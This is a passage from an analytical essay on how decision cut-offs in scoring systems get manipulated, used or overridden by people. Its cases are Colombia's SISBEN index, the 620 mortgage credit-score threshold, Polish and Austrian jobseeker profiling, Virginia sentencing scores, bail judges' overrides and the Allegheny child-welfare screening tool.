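Here *R* is the value of winning to the mayor, *b* is the value of eligibility to a voter, and *k* is how strongly such favours affect the chance of winning. The effect *k* is greater in a close race. Publishing the formula reduced *c*, because officials could then work out which answers to change.

The model predicts more manipulation where elections are close, and the data support this. In the six months before an election, the drop at the cut-off was 0.18 of a standard deviation larger, or roughly 15% of the average drop, in municipalities where the previous winner's margin was 18 percentage points narrower. Camacho and Conover found no significant link in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. But the estimates are imprecise, and the one for a year earlier (0.07) is not clearly different from 0.18.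 Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's next candidate or run for another office later.

Manipulation also seems to have been slightly less common where more people could notice it. In the published version's web appendix, municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation had smaller drops at the cut-off. The differences were 0.03 to 0.07 of a standard deviation, and these municipalities differ from others in many other ways.

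### Three million altered scores

By a rough calculation in the 2010 draft, about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, in a country of about 40 million. This equalled a third of the number who, according to household surveys, should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget.

Not all of this money was necessarily wasted. In 1993 the average person with a score of 47 lived on about $49 a month, compared with $682 for people scoring above 75. A family whose score was lowered from 49 to 46 was probably almost as poor as the newly eligible families at 47, so the loss was small if most false scores were only slightly below the true ones. The loss was larger if mayors rewarded supporters who were much better off, or if the extra beneficiaries took places that poorer people needed. Camacho and Conover accept that some of the manipulation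 may have helped people in real need.

The index still had some use despite the manipulation. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012), in *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, judged the index's targeting of subsidised health insurance acceptable in both 1997 and 2003. Even a manipulated score may direct more money to the poor than local officials would if they chose recipients without one, though none of these studies tested this.

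### Three redesigns

The second version of SISBEN, which began to replace the first in 2003, used a secret formula. Its designers dropped the question about income, which was easy to falsify, and added the official grade, or stratum, that Colombia assigns to residential areas. The stratum became the most important item in the score. The government also restricted interviews and new awards during election campaigns, and combined the municipal records in a national database.

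Secrecy made manipulation harder but did not end it. After the second version had been in use for almost seven years, the Universidad de los Andes described it as more robust but noted signs that the stratum was false in some records. CONPES, the government council that sets Colombia's economic and social policy, explained how this happened in its review *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016). People asked officials to record a lower stratum, and nobody checked.

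The third version, in use from 2011, left out the stratum and let each programme choose its own cut-off. This should have reduced the bunching at any single score, but a lower score now qualified people for more programmes, so they had a reason to lower their scores further. Between 2011 and 2015 the number of people with scores under 30, who could enter almost every national programme, grew by 13% a year, while the number with scores from 30 to 50 shrank. Over the same period the share of Colombians in income poverty fell from 34% to 28%.

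Old records explain part of this contrast. By 2016, 74% of people in the database had records from 2009 to 2011, and many families avoided updating theirs because they feared losing benefits. But some answers look false. One type of housing made up no more than 7% of homes in national surveys but 24% to 43% of those in SISBEN, depending on the area. The database covered about three-quarters of the population, so even if it had included every such home in the country, the share should have been only about 10%. CONPES describes a family whose score fell from 12 to 5.1 when it reported living in a single room instead of a house, with no other change.

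Keeping the formula secret had limited effect because municipalities could calculate a provisional score before they sent in their data. Officials and residents could change answers and see which changes lowered the score. Secrecy, which the publisher of Idaho's scoring booklet also wanted, offers limited protection if people can test different answers.

This evidence does not show what happened to bunching after the first version. The university's note and the government's review rely on unusual answers and on growth in the number of low scores, not on counts just above and below each cut-off. Each programme now has its own cut-off, so a researcher would have to test each one separately.

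The fourth version, approved in December 2016, changed both the score and the checks. It estimates income with a model fitted to a national household survey, in which people have less reason to lie, and uses separate estimates for the urban and rural parts of each region. Municipalities can no longer calculate trial scores. The national planning department announced in *Aprobada reforma al Sisbén para hacer justicia social* (Departamento Nacional de Planeación, 2016) that it would compare records with 24 other databases and suspend interviews from January to July 2018, around the elections. It also promised that families would keep some benefits for a fixed period even if their scores rose, which gives people less reason to hide an improvement in their lives.

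By August 2016, the department had found 384,000 suspicious records, about 1% of the total, using only two outside databases. In the same announcement, it estimated that errors in the scoring method left about 3.7 million poor people outside subsidised health insurance. On these figures, scoring errors affected almost ten times as many people as detected cheating did, although much of the cheating must have gone undetected.

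Stricter checks can also harm honest people. About 34 million people are now in the fourth version, according to El Cronista. The department blocks inconsistent records and deletes people whose records stay blocked for three months. In 2016, CONPES counted 2.6 million records in which the type of identity document did not match the person's age, and blamed handwritten forms and typing errors. If similar errors persist, some poor families will lose their place because of faulty paperwork.

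### Why American lenders cared about 620

American lenders often sell the mortgages they make. In securitisation, a financial company pools thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to investigate the applicant than one that plans to keep it, because most of the loss from a default will fall on somebody else.

Investors see a few recorded facts about each loan, such as the size of the deposit and the borrower's FICO score, a number from 300 to 850 that predicts repayment from credit history. They do not see what a loan officer might learn by talking to the applicant. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives examples of this "soft" information, such as the borrower's job security and upcoming large expenses.

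In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tested whether selling loans weakened these checks. They argued that investors followed a rule of thumb which made them more willing to buy a loan if the borrower's score was at least 620. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, but a loan to the borrower with 621 was easier to sell. Any sudden difference between borrowers just below and just above 620 should therefore reflect how lenders treated them.

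The study covered subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit histories. Among loans that required little documentation, lenders made many more just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, by about 10% to 25%, although a higher score normally means fewer defaults. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loans easily.

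An invented example shows how weaker checks above a cut-off can raise both lending and the default rate. Suppose 100 applicants score 619 and another 100 score 621. In each group, 80 people have a 5% risk of default and the other 20, whose jobs are insecure, have a 30% risk. The recorded data are the same for everyone. Below 620 the lender phones employers and rejects the 20, so it makes 80 loans and 4 default. Above 620 it does not phone, so it makes 100 loans and 10 default. Lending rises by a quarter at the cut-off and the default rate doubles from 5% to 10%, even though the two groups have the same mix of risks.

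A count of loans at each score would show a jump at 620, much like the drop in Colombia at 47, but here nobody has altered a score. An uneven count shows only that something changes at the line, and researchers need other evidence to find out what. In Colombia, household surveys showed that the population's true scores were smooth around 47. In the mortgage market, later defaults pointed to weaker checks. Keys and colleagues also ran tests to rule out differences in the kinds of borrower or investor on each side of the line.

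### Default models that stopped working

Weaker checks can also make a forecast inaccurate even when all its inputs are true. In the example, a model fitted while lenders phoned every employer would be calibrated, predicting a 5% default rate for borrowers with these recorded data. If lenders then stopped phoning, the model would still predict 5%, but 10% would default. The model never included information about jobs, but its accuracy depended on loan officers using that information to turn people away.

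Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, looked for this effect in securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had more incentive to approve borrowers who looked good on the characteristics investors saw, even if other facts suggested a higher risk. A model fitted to the years with little securitisation predicted too few defaults in later years. The errors were largest for borrowers about whom soft information was most valuable. "When incentives change, the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes," Rajan said in the University of Michigan article.

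Interest rates provided a second test. Lenders usually charge more when they learn something worrying about a borrower, so the rate reflects information missing from the recorded data. Rajan and colleagues found that the rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased, as one would expect if lenders had stopped collecting or using that information.

Falling house prices are an alternative explanation, since they cause defaults even among borrowers who passed every check. They alone would not explain the change in what interest rates predicted, but they could explain part of the pattern in the errors if the borrowers for whom soft information mattered most also had the smallest deposits. Default models have also failed in periods when private companies securitised hardly any mortgages, so lost information can be only one of several causes.

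Lenders who relied on recorded data made default models less accurate, whereas the staff in the nursing-home example made a forecast look more accurate. Investors could see the failure only after the loans had gone bad.

### Did investors or lenders create the line?

The economists Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman accept that lending and defaults both jump at a score of 620, but they attribute the jumps to a rule lenders used to decide how carefully to examine an application, whether or not they meant to sell the loan. The rule came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and tell lenders how to assess them. In the 1990s the companies released research showing that borrowers with scores below 620 accounted for about half of all defaults, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. In their guidelines, they then told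 lenders to examine applicants below 620 more closely.

Such a rule can make sense even for a lender that keeps every loan. Suppose a thorough check costs $500 and each bad loan it prevents saves $20,000. The check pays for itself if it stops at least one bad loan in every 40 applications. If bad loans become rarer than that at a score of about 620, the lender should check everyone below 620 and nobody above. Defaults will then jump just above 620, where the checks stop, because preventing them would cost more than it saved, not because the lender is careless with other people's money.

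Under both explanations, loans and defaults should jump just above 620, so those jumps can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The share of loans that lenders sell is a better test, because it should also jump there if investors' preferences created the cut-off. In their main sample of loans that met the two companies' standards, Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in lending and defaults but none in the share sold.

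Keys and colleagues replied that this sample improperly mixed loans sold to private securitisers with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) set out and answered these objections. They defended their explanation again in *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014).

*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) compared prime and subprime mortgages, including loans that banks had kept. It found that securitisation affected screening in the subprime market for low-documentation loans, and that part of the effect came through the time a lender needed to sell a loan. This weakens the test based on the share of loans sold. If lenders eventually sell nearly all their loans on both sides of 620 but sell those above it sooner, the share sold will not jump at 620, even though loans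 above it are easier to sell.

The dispute remains open for low-documentation subprime loans, where soft information matters most and the two sides disagree about which sample to use. For ordinary loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, Bubb and Kaufman have the better case, because the jumps appeared without any change in the share of loans sold. Rajan and colleagues' findings do not depend on this dispute, since they come from changes over time rather than a comparison at the 620 cut-off.

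On either account, a small difference in score changed how much a lender found out about an applicant, and some borrowers above the line got loans that closer checks would have prevented. In 2010 the Dodd–Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, required companies that securitise loans to keep part of the risk. If Keys and colleagues are right, this should encourage more careful checks above the line, but Bubb and Kaufman's account implies that lenders would have good reason to keep using a cut-off even if they held all of the risk.

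## Jobseekers sorted by predicted chances in Poland and Austria

American lenders used a cut-off to decide how closely to examine an applicant, and employment offices in Poland and Austria designed cut-offs to decide how much help an unemployed person would get. Poland and Austria both let caseworkers change the result, but Polish caseworkers hardly ever did. Austrian courts spent five years considering whether letting caseworkers make the final decision was enough to make such a system lawful.

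### Poland's three profiles

In May 2014 the Polish labour ministry introduced a scoring system that assigned each unemployed person one of three profiles, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool, reports that officials expected it to standardise local offices' work and make it more efficient.

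The software combined eight facts from the registration form with 15 answers from an interview, writes the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, who worked on a report about the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The caseworker had to choose each answer from a fixed list. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to the digital-rights review GISWatch, and the final calculation determined the profile:

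| Profile | Share of jobseekers | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Mainly job offers |
| II | 65% | Most programmes, including training |
| III | 33% | Very few programmes |

Hardly anyone had the first profile, so the boundary that mattered was between the second and the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that people in the third profile, whom the system classed as lacking "employment potential", were formally shut out of most programmes.

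AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that jobseekers had no right to learn how the computer had reached their profile or to challenge it, so only the caseworker could correct a mistake. According to official figures, caseworkers changed the profile in fewer than one in 100 cases. They said they had too little time to think about each profile and feared having to justify changes to their supervisors. Some also believed that the computer was more objective than they were.

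It is hard to believe that overrides were so rare because the profiles were nearly always right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, examined the tool's statistics and concluded that its data on jobseekers were unreliable and that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. Caseworkers who felt free to disagree with such a tool would probably have found errors in more than one profile in 100. The number of overrides may still understate how often they intervened, because caseworkers could also influence the result by choosing a different answer during the interview, which would not count as an override.

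The Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016) objected that the criteria, which included disability and place of residence, led to discrimination. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later criticised profiling as ineffective. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal found the arrangement unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out which personal data the offices collected for profiling. The Tribunal did not decide whether the scores were accurate or whether a state may ration help by score. Parliament abolished profiling in 2019 rather than trying to write the same questionnaire into a statute.

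### Austria's two forecasts

The Polish points did not come from records of who had found work. Those of Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), did. Its model, known as AMAS, used the work histories of 1.2 million clients to predict two outcomes. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, the developer's documentation, define the groups as follows:

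- High chances: a chance of more than 66% of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months.
- Low chances: a chance of less than 25% of at least 180 days of unsubsidised work in the next two years.
- Medium chances: everybody else.

Like Idaho's budget formula, the model starts with a constant and adds or subtracts an amount for each characteristic. It then converts the sum into a probability:

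chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

The AMS model used sex, age group, citizenship, education, health, caring duties, occupation, work history and the local labour market. AMS used 96 versions of it, depending on the outcome predicted, how long the person had been unemployed and how complete the records were. None included motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

Holl and colleagues print one full equation, for the seven-month outcome at the start of unemployment. Their reference case is a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, a service job, a favourable local labour market, steady work over the past four years and no earlier spell of unemployment. The equation gives him a 52% chance. If he had registered as unemployed in at least three of those four years, it would give him 89%, probably because people with seasonal jobs lose them every year and soon get them back. The model uses 90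 days of work as a proxy for a lasting job, and a waiter whom a ski hotel lays off every spring easily works that long. The model would place him in the group that gets the least help, although training might lead him to steadier work.

The equation also subtracts 0.14 for women and another 0.15 for women with caring duties. Men get no deduction for caring duties, which AMS said had no effect on their employment in its data. The deductions caused a public outcry, but their effect on support is not straightforward. In *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's equal-treatment ombud, AMS reported that women were over-represented in the medium group and under-represented in the other two. Older people and refugees were over-represented in the low group, so they had more to lose from the lower cut-off.

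### What each group would get

AMS wanted to concentrate costly support on the medium group. It argued that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the other two groups' chances of being hired (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*). The number of jobseekers had risen steeply from 2011 to 2017 while the budget stagnated, and Austria's Court of Auditors and the government were pressing AMS to become more efficient.

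People with low chances could still get support, and could choose between the ordinary advice centres and outside organisations that offered at least twice as much contact with an adviser. AMS also planned to pay employers larger hiring subsidies for people with lower chances. But it wanted to allow the most expensive measures, such as intensive training for skilled trades, only if an adviser expected them to succeed. AMS described the outside support as a way to free its own staff's time for people with medium chances. Allhutter and colleagues note that the Court of Auditors expected the alternative offers to need fewer resources.

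People with high chances would receive little advice and no long courses. AMS argued that a long course tends to prolong their unemployment, which makes sense if they would otherwise have started a job before it ended.

### How accurate the forecasts were

AMS stated that its predictions at the start of unemployment were at least 80% accurate for the high group and 85% for the low group. This means that at least 80 of every 100 people in the high group worked 90 days in the next seven months, and no more than 15 of every 100 in the low group worked 180 days in the next two years.

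These figures depend on the cut-offs. In the same letter, AMS explained that it had set the cut-offs at 66% and 25% to reach this accuracy. Suppose that a model is calibrated and that jobseekers' chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Of those above 66%, 83% would succeed. Raising the cut-off to 80% would increase the high group's success rate to 90% without any improvement in the model. Allhutter and colleagues add that the developer gave no accuracy figures for the medium group, where AMS had deliberately let errors accumulate so that fewer people would lose support by mistake.

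The 80% figure is also an average over the whole group. A calibrated forecast of 67% is wrong for about one person in three, and people near the cut-off are the ones whose support depends on the forecast.

### One percentage point

Two women of 29 register with AMS on the same day. Both have finished an apprenticeship and work in services. Neither has caring duties or health problems. Both have worked steadily apart from one short spell of unemployment, and they live in the same district, which has the third of AMS's five types of local labour market. The only difference is that the first woman is an Austrian citizen and the second is a citizen of a country outside the EU. The published equation gives:

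first woman: 0.10 − 0.14 + 0.28 + 0.65 − 0.18 = 0.71, a chance of 67.0%

second woman: 0.71 − 0.05 = 0.66, a chance of 65.9%

The first woman goes into the high group and the second into the medium group. The second woman therefore gets more advice, and only she can take a long course. When the first woman turns 30, her predicted chance drops to 64.1% and she qualifies for the course too.

The forecast cannot support such a distinction. Each woman either finds work or does not, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast has a typical error of √(0.66 × 0.34), or 47 percentage points, for one person at this level. This is more than forty times the gap between the two women's predicted chances. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 23% chance that only the first woman finds work, a 22% chance that only the second does, and a 55% chance that they have the same result. The published coefficients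 are also rounded to two decimals, which alone could shift either woman's predicted chance by half a point or more.

A service with limited places has to set a cutoff. A small difference in predicted chances matters less if the groups on either side get similar help, or if an adviser reviews people close to the cutoff. Allhutter and colleagues found no guidance on these borderline cases in the developer's original documentation.

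### A low chance of work and a low benefit from help

AMS argued that support should go where it helps most. This is a sensible aim, but the model does not measure it. The benefit of a programme is the difference between a person's chance of work with the programme and without it. The model predicts only whether people will find work, and it learned from clients who had received varying amounts of help. For people with the same characteristics, its prediction is therefore a mixture:

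predicted chance = chance without help + (share who got help × benefit of help)

Two groups of jobseekers can have the same prediction and very different benefits. In this invented example, half of each group took a training course in the past:

| | Chance without the course | Chance with the course | Benefit | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 20% |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 20% |

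Both groups fall below AMS's lower cut-off. Keeping them out of an expensive course saves money in group B, but in group A it excludes people whose chances the course would triple. If the office gives a group A person's place to somebody with medium chances, whose chance the course raises from 48% to 53%, the gain is 5 percentage points instead of 20.

The policy could still work if jobseekers with low chances usually gained little from the programmes. A course may do little for someone whose main obstacle is a serious illness. But a person with few qualifications may have low chances because nobody has trained them. Only data on the effects of programmes can show which pattern is more common.

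*Algorithmic Profiling*, a study published by the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes were less effective for people whose chances the AMS model predicted to be low than for those with medium chances. Moving resources from the low to the medium group, as AMS had proposed, did not bring the expected gains in efficiency. For example, if a programme raises the chance of finding work by 8 percentage points in both groups, moving 1,000 places from the low group to the medium group would mean that 80 fewer people find work in the low group and 80 more in the medium group.

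A lack of evidence for a difference does not prove that the effects are equal, and some individual programmes may well suit the medium group better. But the proposal to shift resources depended on such a difference. The study recommends giving priority to the most disadvantaged jobseekers, which also requires a value judgment. If the effects are equal, both groups have an equal claim on efficiency grounds, and only a concern for need would put the low group first. The finding does not affect AMS's case for keeping people with high chances out of long courses.

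If AMS had successfully helped the low group, its stated accuracy would also have fallen. Austria's Ombudsman Board, which Allhutter and colleagues quote, made the related argument that if the forecasts of poor chances had proved correct, AMS had not responded adequately to the risk.

### The adviser's final word

AMS's other defence was that the model only assisted its staff. Advisers were to question the computed chance, discuss it with the jobseeker and correct it if necessary. In its training slides, AMS (2020) called the model a "second opinion". It also listed exceptions there. Advisers did not have the last word if an AMS rule fixed the jobseeker's group, as it did for young people, or if a separate "Perspektivencheck" (prospects check) gave a different result.

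There was a case for giving advisers such a second opinion. According to the Ombudsman Board, advisers tended to rate people's chances lower than the software did. AMS saw this as a reason to trust the model, and argued that it should be compared with advisers working alone, not with a perfect forecast. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the advisers may just have been cautious about people at risk of long-term unemployment. Comparing both sets of ratings with what later happened would help settle this, though it would not show who benefits from support.

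### Five years in court

AMS tested the model from late 2018 and planned to require advisers to use it from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned its use from that date unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that no statute clearly allowed this kind of profiling. It also feared that advisers with little time for each client would routinely adopt the computed value, and noted that AMS's internal instructions were not legally binding.

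The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020 because advisers made the final decision. The authority appealed to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. That court accepted that existing law let AMS process the data to assess people's chances, but it overturned the judgment because of how it had treated the advisers' role (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). Two weeks earlier, the EU's top court had ruled in a credit-scoring case that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it largely determines what someone else does. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore reasoned that an adviser's final say did not rule out an automated decision, and that the lower court should have established how much the score influenced advisers' decisions.

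On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* summarises its findings. Advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their chances. They could see which characteristics had driven the result, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. People in the low group could still get 90–95% of support measures and were excluded only from expensive specialised training. The court concluded that the advisers' role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

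These safeguards go further than just letting advisers override the score. AMS offices also monitored how often advisers changed it, so that managers could step in if someone accepted it too routinely. Staff usually have to defend each departure from a score, but here they could be questioned for departing from it too rarely. An adviser could still satisfy such a check by altering a few values at random. But compulsory use never began, so the court could judge only the pilot, the training and the rules. Poland's caseworkers could also change a profile, and how rarely they did so became clear only once the system was running nationwide.

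Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Eurofound, an EU agency, wrote that the decision supports the tool's continued use, but AMS had already deleted everything connected with the model in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, because the ban also covered storing the data. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, said after the ruling that the service would not revive the model. He added that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of regression.

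## Courts and child protection, where staff may override the score

Polish caseworkers changed fewer than one profile in 100, and Austria never made its model compulsory, so neither country's experience shows whether staff make better decisions by overruling a score than by following it. American judges and child-protection workers overrule scores much more often, and researchers have compared many of their decisions with what happened afterwards. Overrides help only if staff gain more from facts the model lacks than they lose by misreading those facts. Most bail judges in one large city lost more than they gained. Child-protection workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado did better, though the evidence on them is less direct.

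### A cut-off set to divert a quarter of offenders

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds for violent offenders, the legislature also set a goal of diverting 25% of non-violent offenders from jail or prison to lighter penalties such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies the risk score that the state's sentencing commission built for this purpose and introduced statewide in July 2002.

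The commission analysed the records of 1,500 non-violent offenders to see which characteristics went with a new conviction for a felony (a serious crime) within three years. It gave each characteristic points and set the cut-off at the total that separated the lowest-risk 25% from the rest. The legislature's quota therefore determined the cut-off, rather than a judgment about how much risk was acceptable.

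The score applied to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If a defendant's total was below the cut-off, a ticked box on the front page of the judge's worksheet recommended "alternative punishment". Virginia judges must justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. For defendants below the cut-off, both alternative punishment and the usual term complied with the guidelines, so a judge could reject the recommendation without explanation. A judge who gave alternative punishment to somebody above the cut-off had to give written reasons.

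Judges diverted 44% of the defendants recommended for diversion and 16% of those who were not. Defendants just below the cut-off, who were recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But the overall incarceration rate did not fall, because judges treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher.

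Suppose 25 of every 100 defendants are below the cut-off. At the observed rates, judges divert 11 of these 25 and 12 of the other 75, or 23 in all. If judges were already diverting 23 of every 100 before the score existed, the score has changed which defendants go to jail but not how many.

Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that this reduced crime, although it still could have if the people who went to jail were now the more dangerous ones. In their main estimate, the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, and most of their other estimates showed no clear change.

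### Why judges departed from the score

Much of the disagreement was about age. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only nine. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. They diverted defendants under 23 six to seven percentage points more often than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence.

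The score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by about 12%, compared with older defendants. If judges had followed the score strictly, the increases would have been 15 points and roughly 50%.

A judge who overrides the score to be lenient towards a high-risk 20-year-old may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that an immature person deserved less punishment, which sentencing law allows. In a study of reoffending, this decision looks like an error. But the score measures only one of the things a judge has to weigh, so its accuracy is not enough to determine whether the override was right.

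Other departures are harder to defend. According to the *Online Appendix* (2023) to Stevenson and Doleac's article, Black defendants received sentences about 15% longer than other defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. The score left out race but included prior incarceration, employment and marital status, which gave Black defendants higher scores on average. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened the racial gap in sentences, though their data could not rule out an increase of about 12%. In the half of courts where judges responded most to the cut-off, relative to white defendants, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentences lengthened by about 17%. Reoffending did not fall in those courts either.

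The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), weighs the longer sentences that strict adherence would have meant for young people against the clear benefit of incarcerating fewer people. In the appendix's simulations, the chance of incarceration falls by 19 percentage points if judges spare everyone below the cut-off, and by 7 points if they give a year in jail to those who would otherwise face prison. Stevenson and Doleac did not simulate the effect on crime, because nobody can observe what an imprisoned person would have done outside.

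Any effect on crime would probably have been small, because the score was a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.58, and a coin toss would get 0.50. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data and reached only 0.59.

Judges relied on the score less over time. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered it, and one judge said, "I also don't go to psychics."

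Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on a separate analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which judges using the score imposed markedly less jail time but appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Shorter terms for low-risk offenders are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change if other offenders got longer terms.

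### Cover for a lenient decision

A score can also change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. In 2001, Virginia introduced another score for people convicted of sex offences. It could only make the sentencing guidelines harsher, by raising the maximum recommended sentence for people with high scores. Yet afterwards, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%.

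Stevenson and Doleac think that a low score gave judges political protection. Judges may face public anger when someone they release commits another crime, but seldom when they jail someone unnecessarily. A judge who releases someone can cite a low score as a second opinion. Several judges told them this, though the sentencing data cannot prove it.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing how serious the consequences of certain decisions are for a judge.

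Public pressure can also push judges to follow a harsh recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Frequent agreement with a score may therefore reflect fear of blame more than trust in the forecast.

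### Bail judges compared with the score

Bail decisions offer a cleaner test of overrides than sentencing because judges have a narrower task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where the law tells bail judges to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges may not use bail to punish, so an override that leads to more misconduct cannot be excused as mercy.

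The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, judges saw two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A score of 6 for a new arrest led to a recommendation to detain, and all other combinations of scores led to a recommendation to release. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

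Angelova and colleagues could not simply count misconduct, because a judge who detains more people will see less of it. They compared each judge with a rule that released the same share of defendants, starting from the lowest scores:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate under the rule

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 144 of them (18%) miss court or are arrested again. If a rule had released the 800 defendants with the lowest scores instead, and 120 of them (15%) would have done so, the judge's discretion added 3 percentage points. A judge who was more lenient than the score's designers but ranked defendants in the same order as the score would match the rule's rate.

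Some of those 800 low scorers were in jail, where they could not miss court or be arrested on the street. To estimate what they would have done if released, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that cases arriving on the same shift went to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. For example, if judges who release 80% of defendants scoring below some limit see 14% misconduct among them, those who release 90% see 15%, and those who release 95% see 15.5%, then extending the line to 100% gives an estimated rate of 16% if everyone below the limit had been released. The method assumes that the line continues in the same way, but other ways of extending it gave similar answers. Without such an estimate, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the score.

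About 90% of the judges did worse than the rule. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random. The remaining 10%, about six judges, had less misconduct than the rule.

The better judges resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the score about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a supervisor could not have told the best judges from the worst by counting overrides.

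The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts outside the score. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges attached far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

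Better prediction may explain only part of the better judges' advantage. These judges set money bail less often and more often required counselling or addiction treatment. If this support helped defendants keep their court dates, it accounts for some of the advantage.

A court might want to let only its best judges override the score, but it would struggle to identify them. The judges handled an average of about 610 cases each over nearly three and a half years and released about 83% of defendants. If a judge's true misconduct rate is 16%, the measured rate will typically differ from it by about 1.6 percentage points through chance alone, which is large compared with an average effect of 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues allowed for this noise when they estimated the share of better judges, but a court would have to assess each judge individually.

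### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse. For most other calls, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending an investigator, or to "screen out" the call.

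In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how it works. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the child again. Both use the child-welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health records of the people named in the call. The software converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of cases at each level, and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the family.

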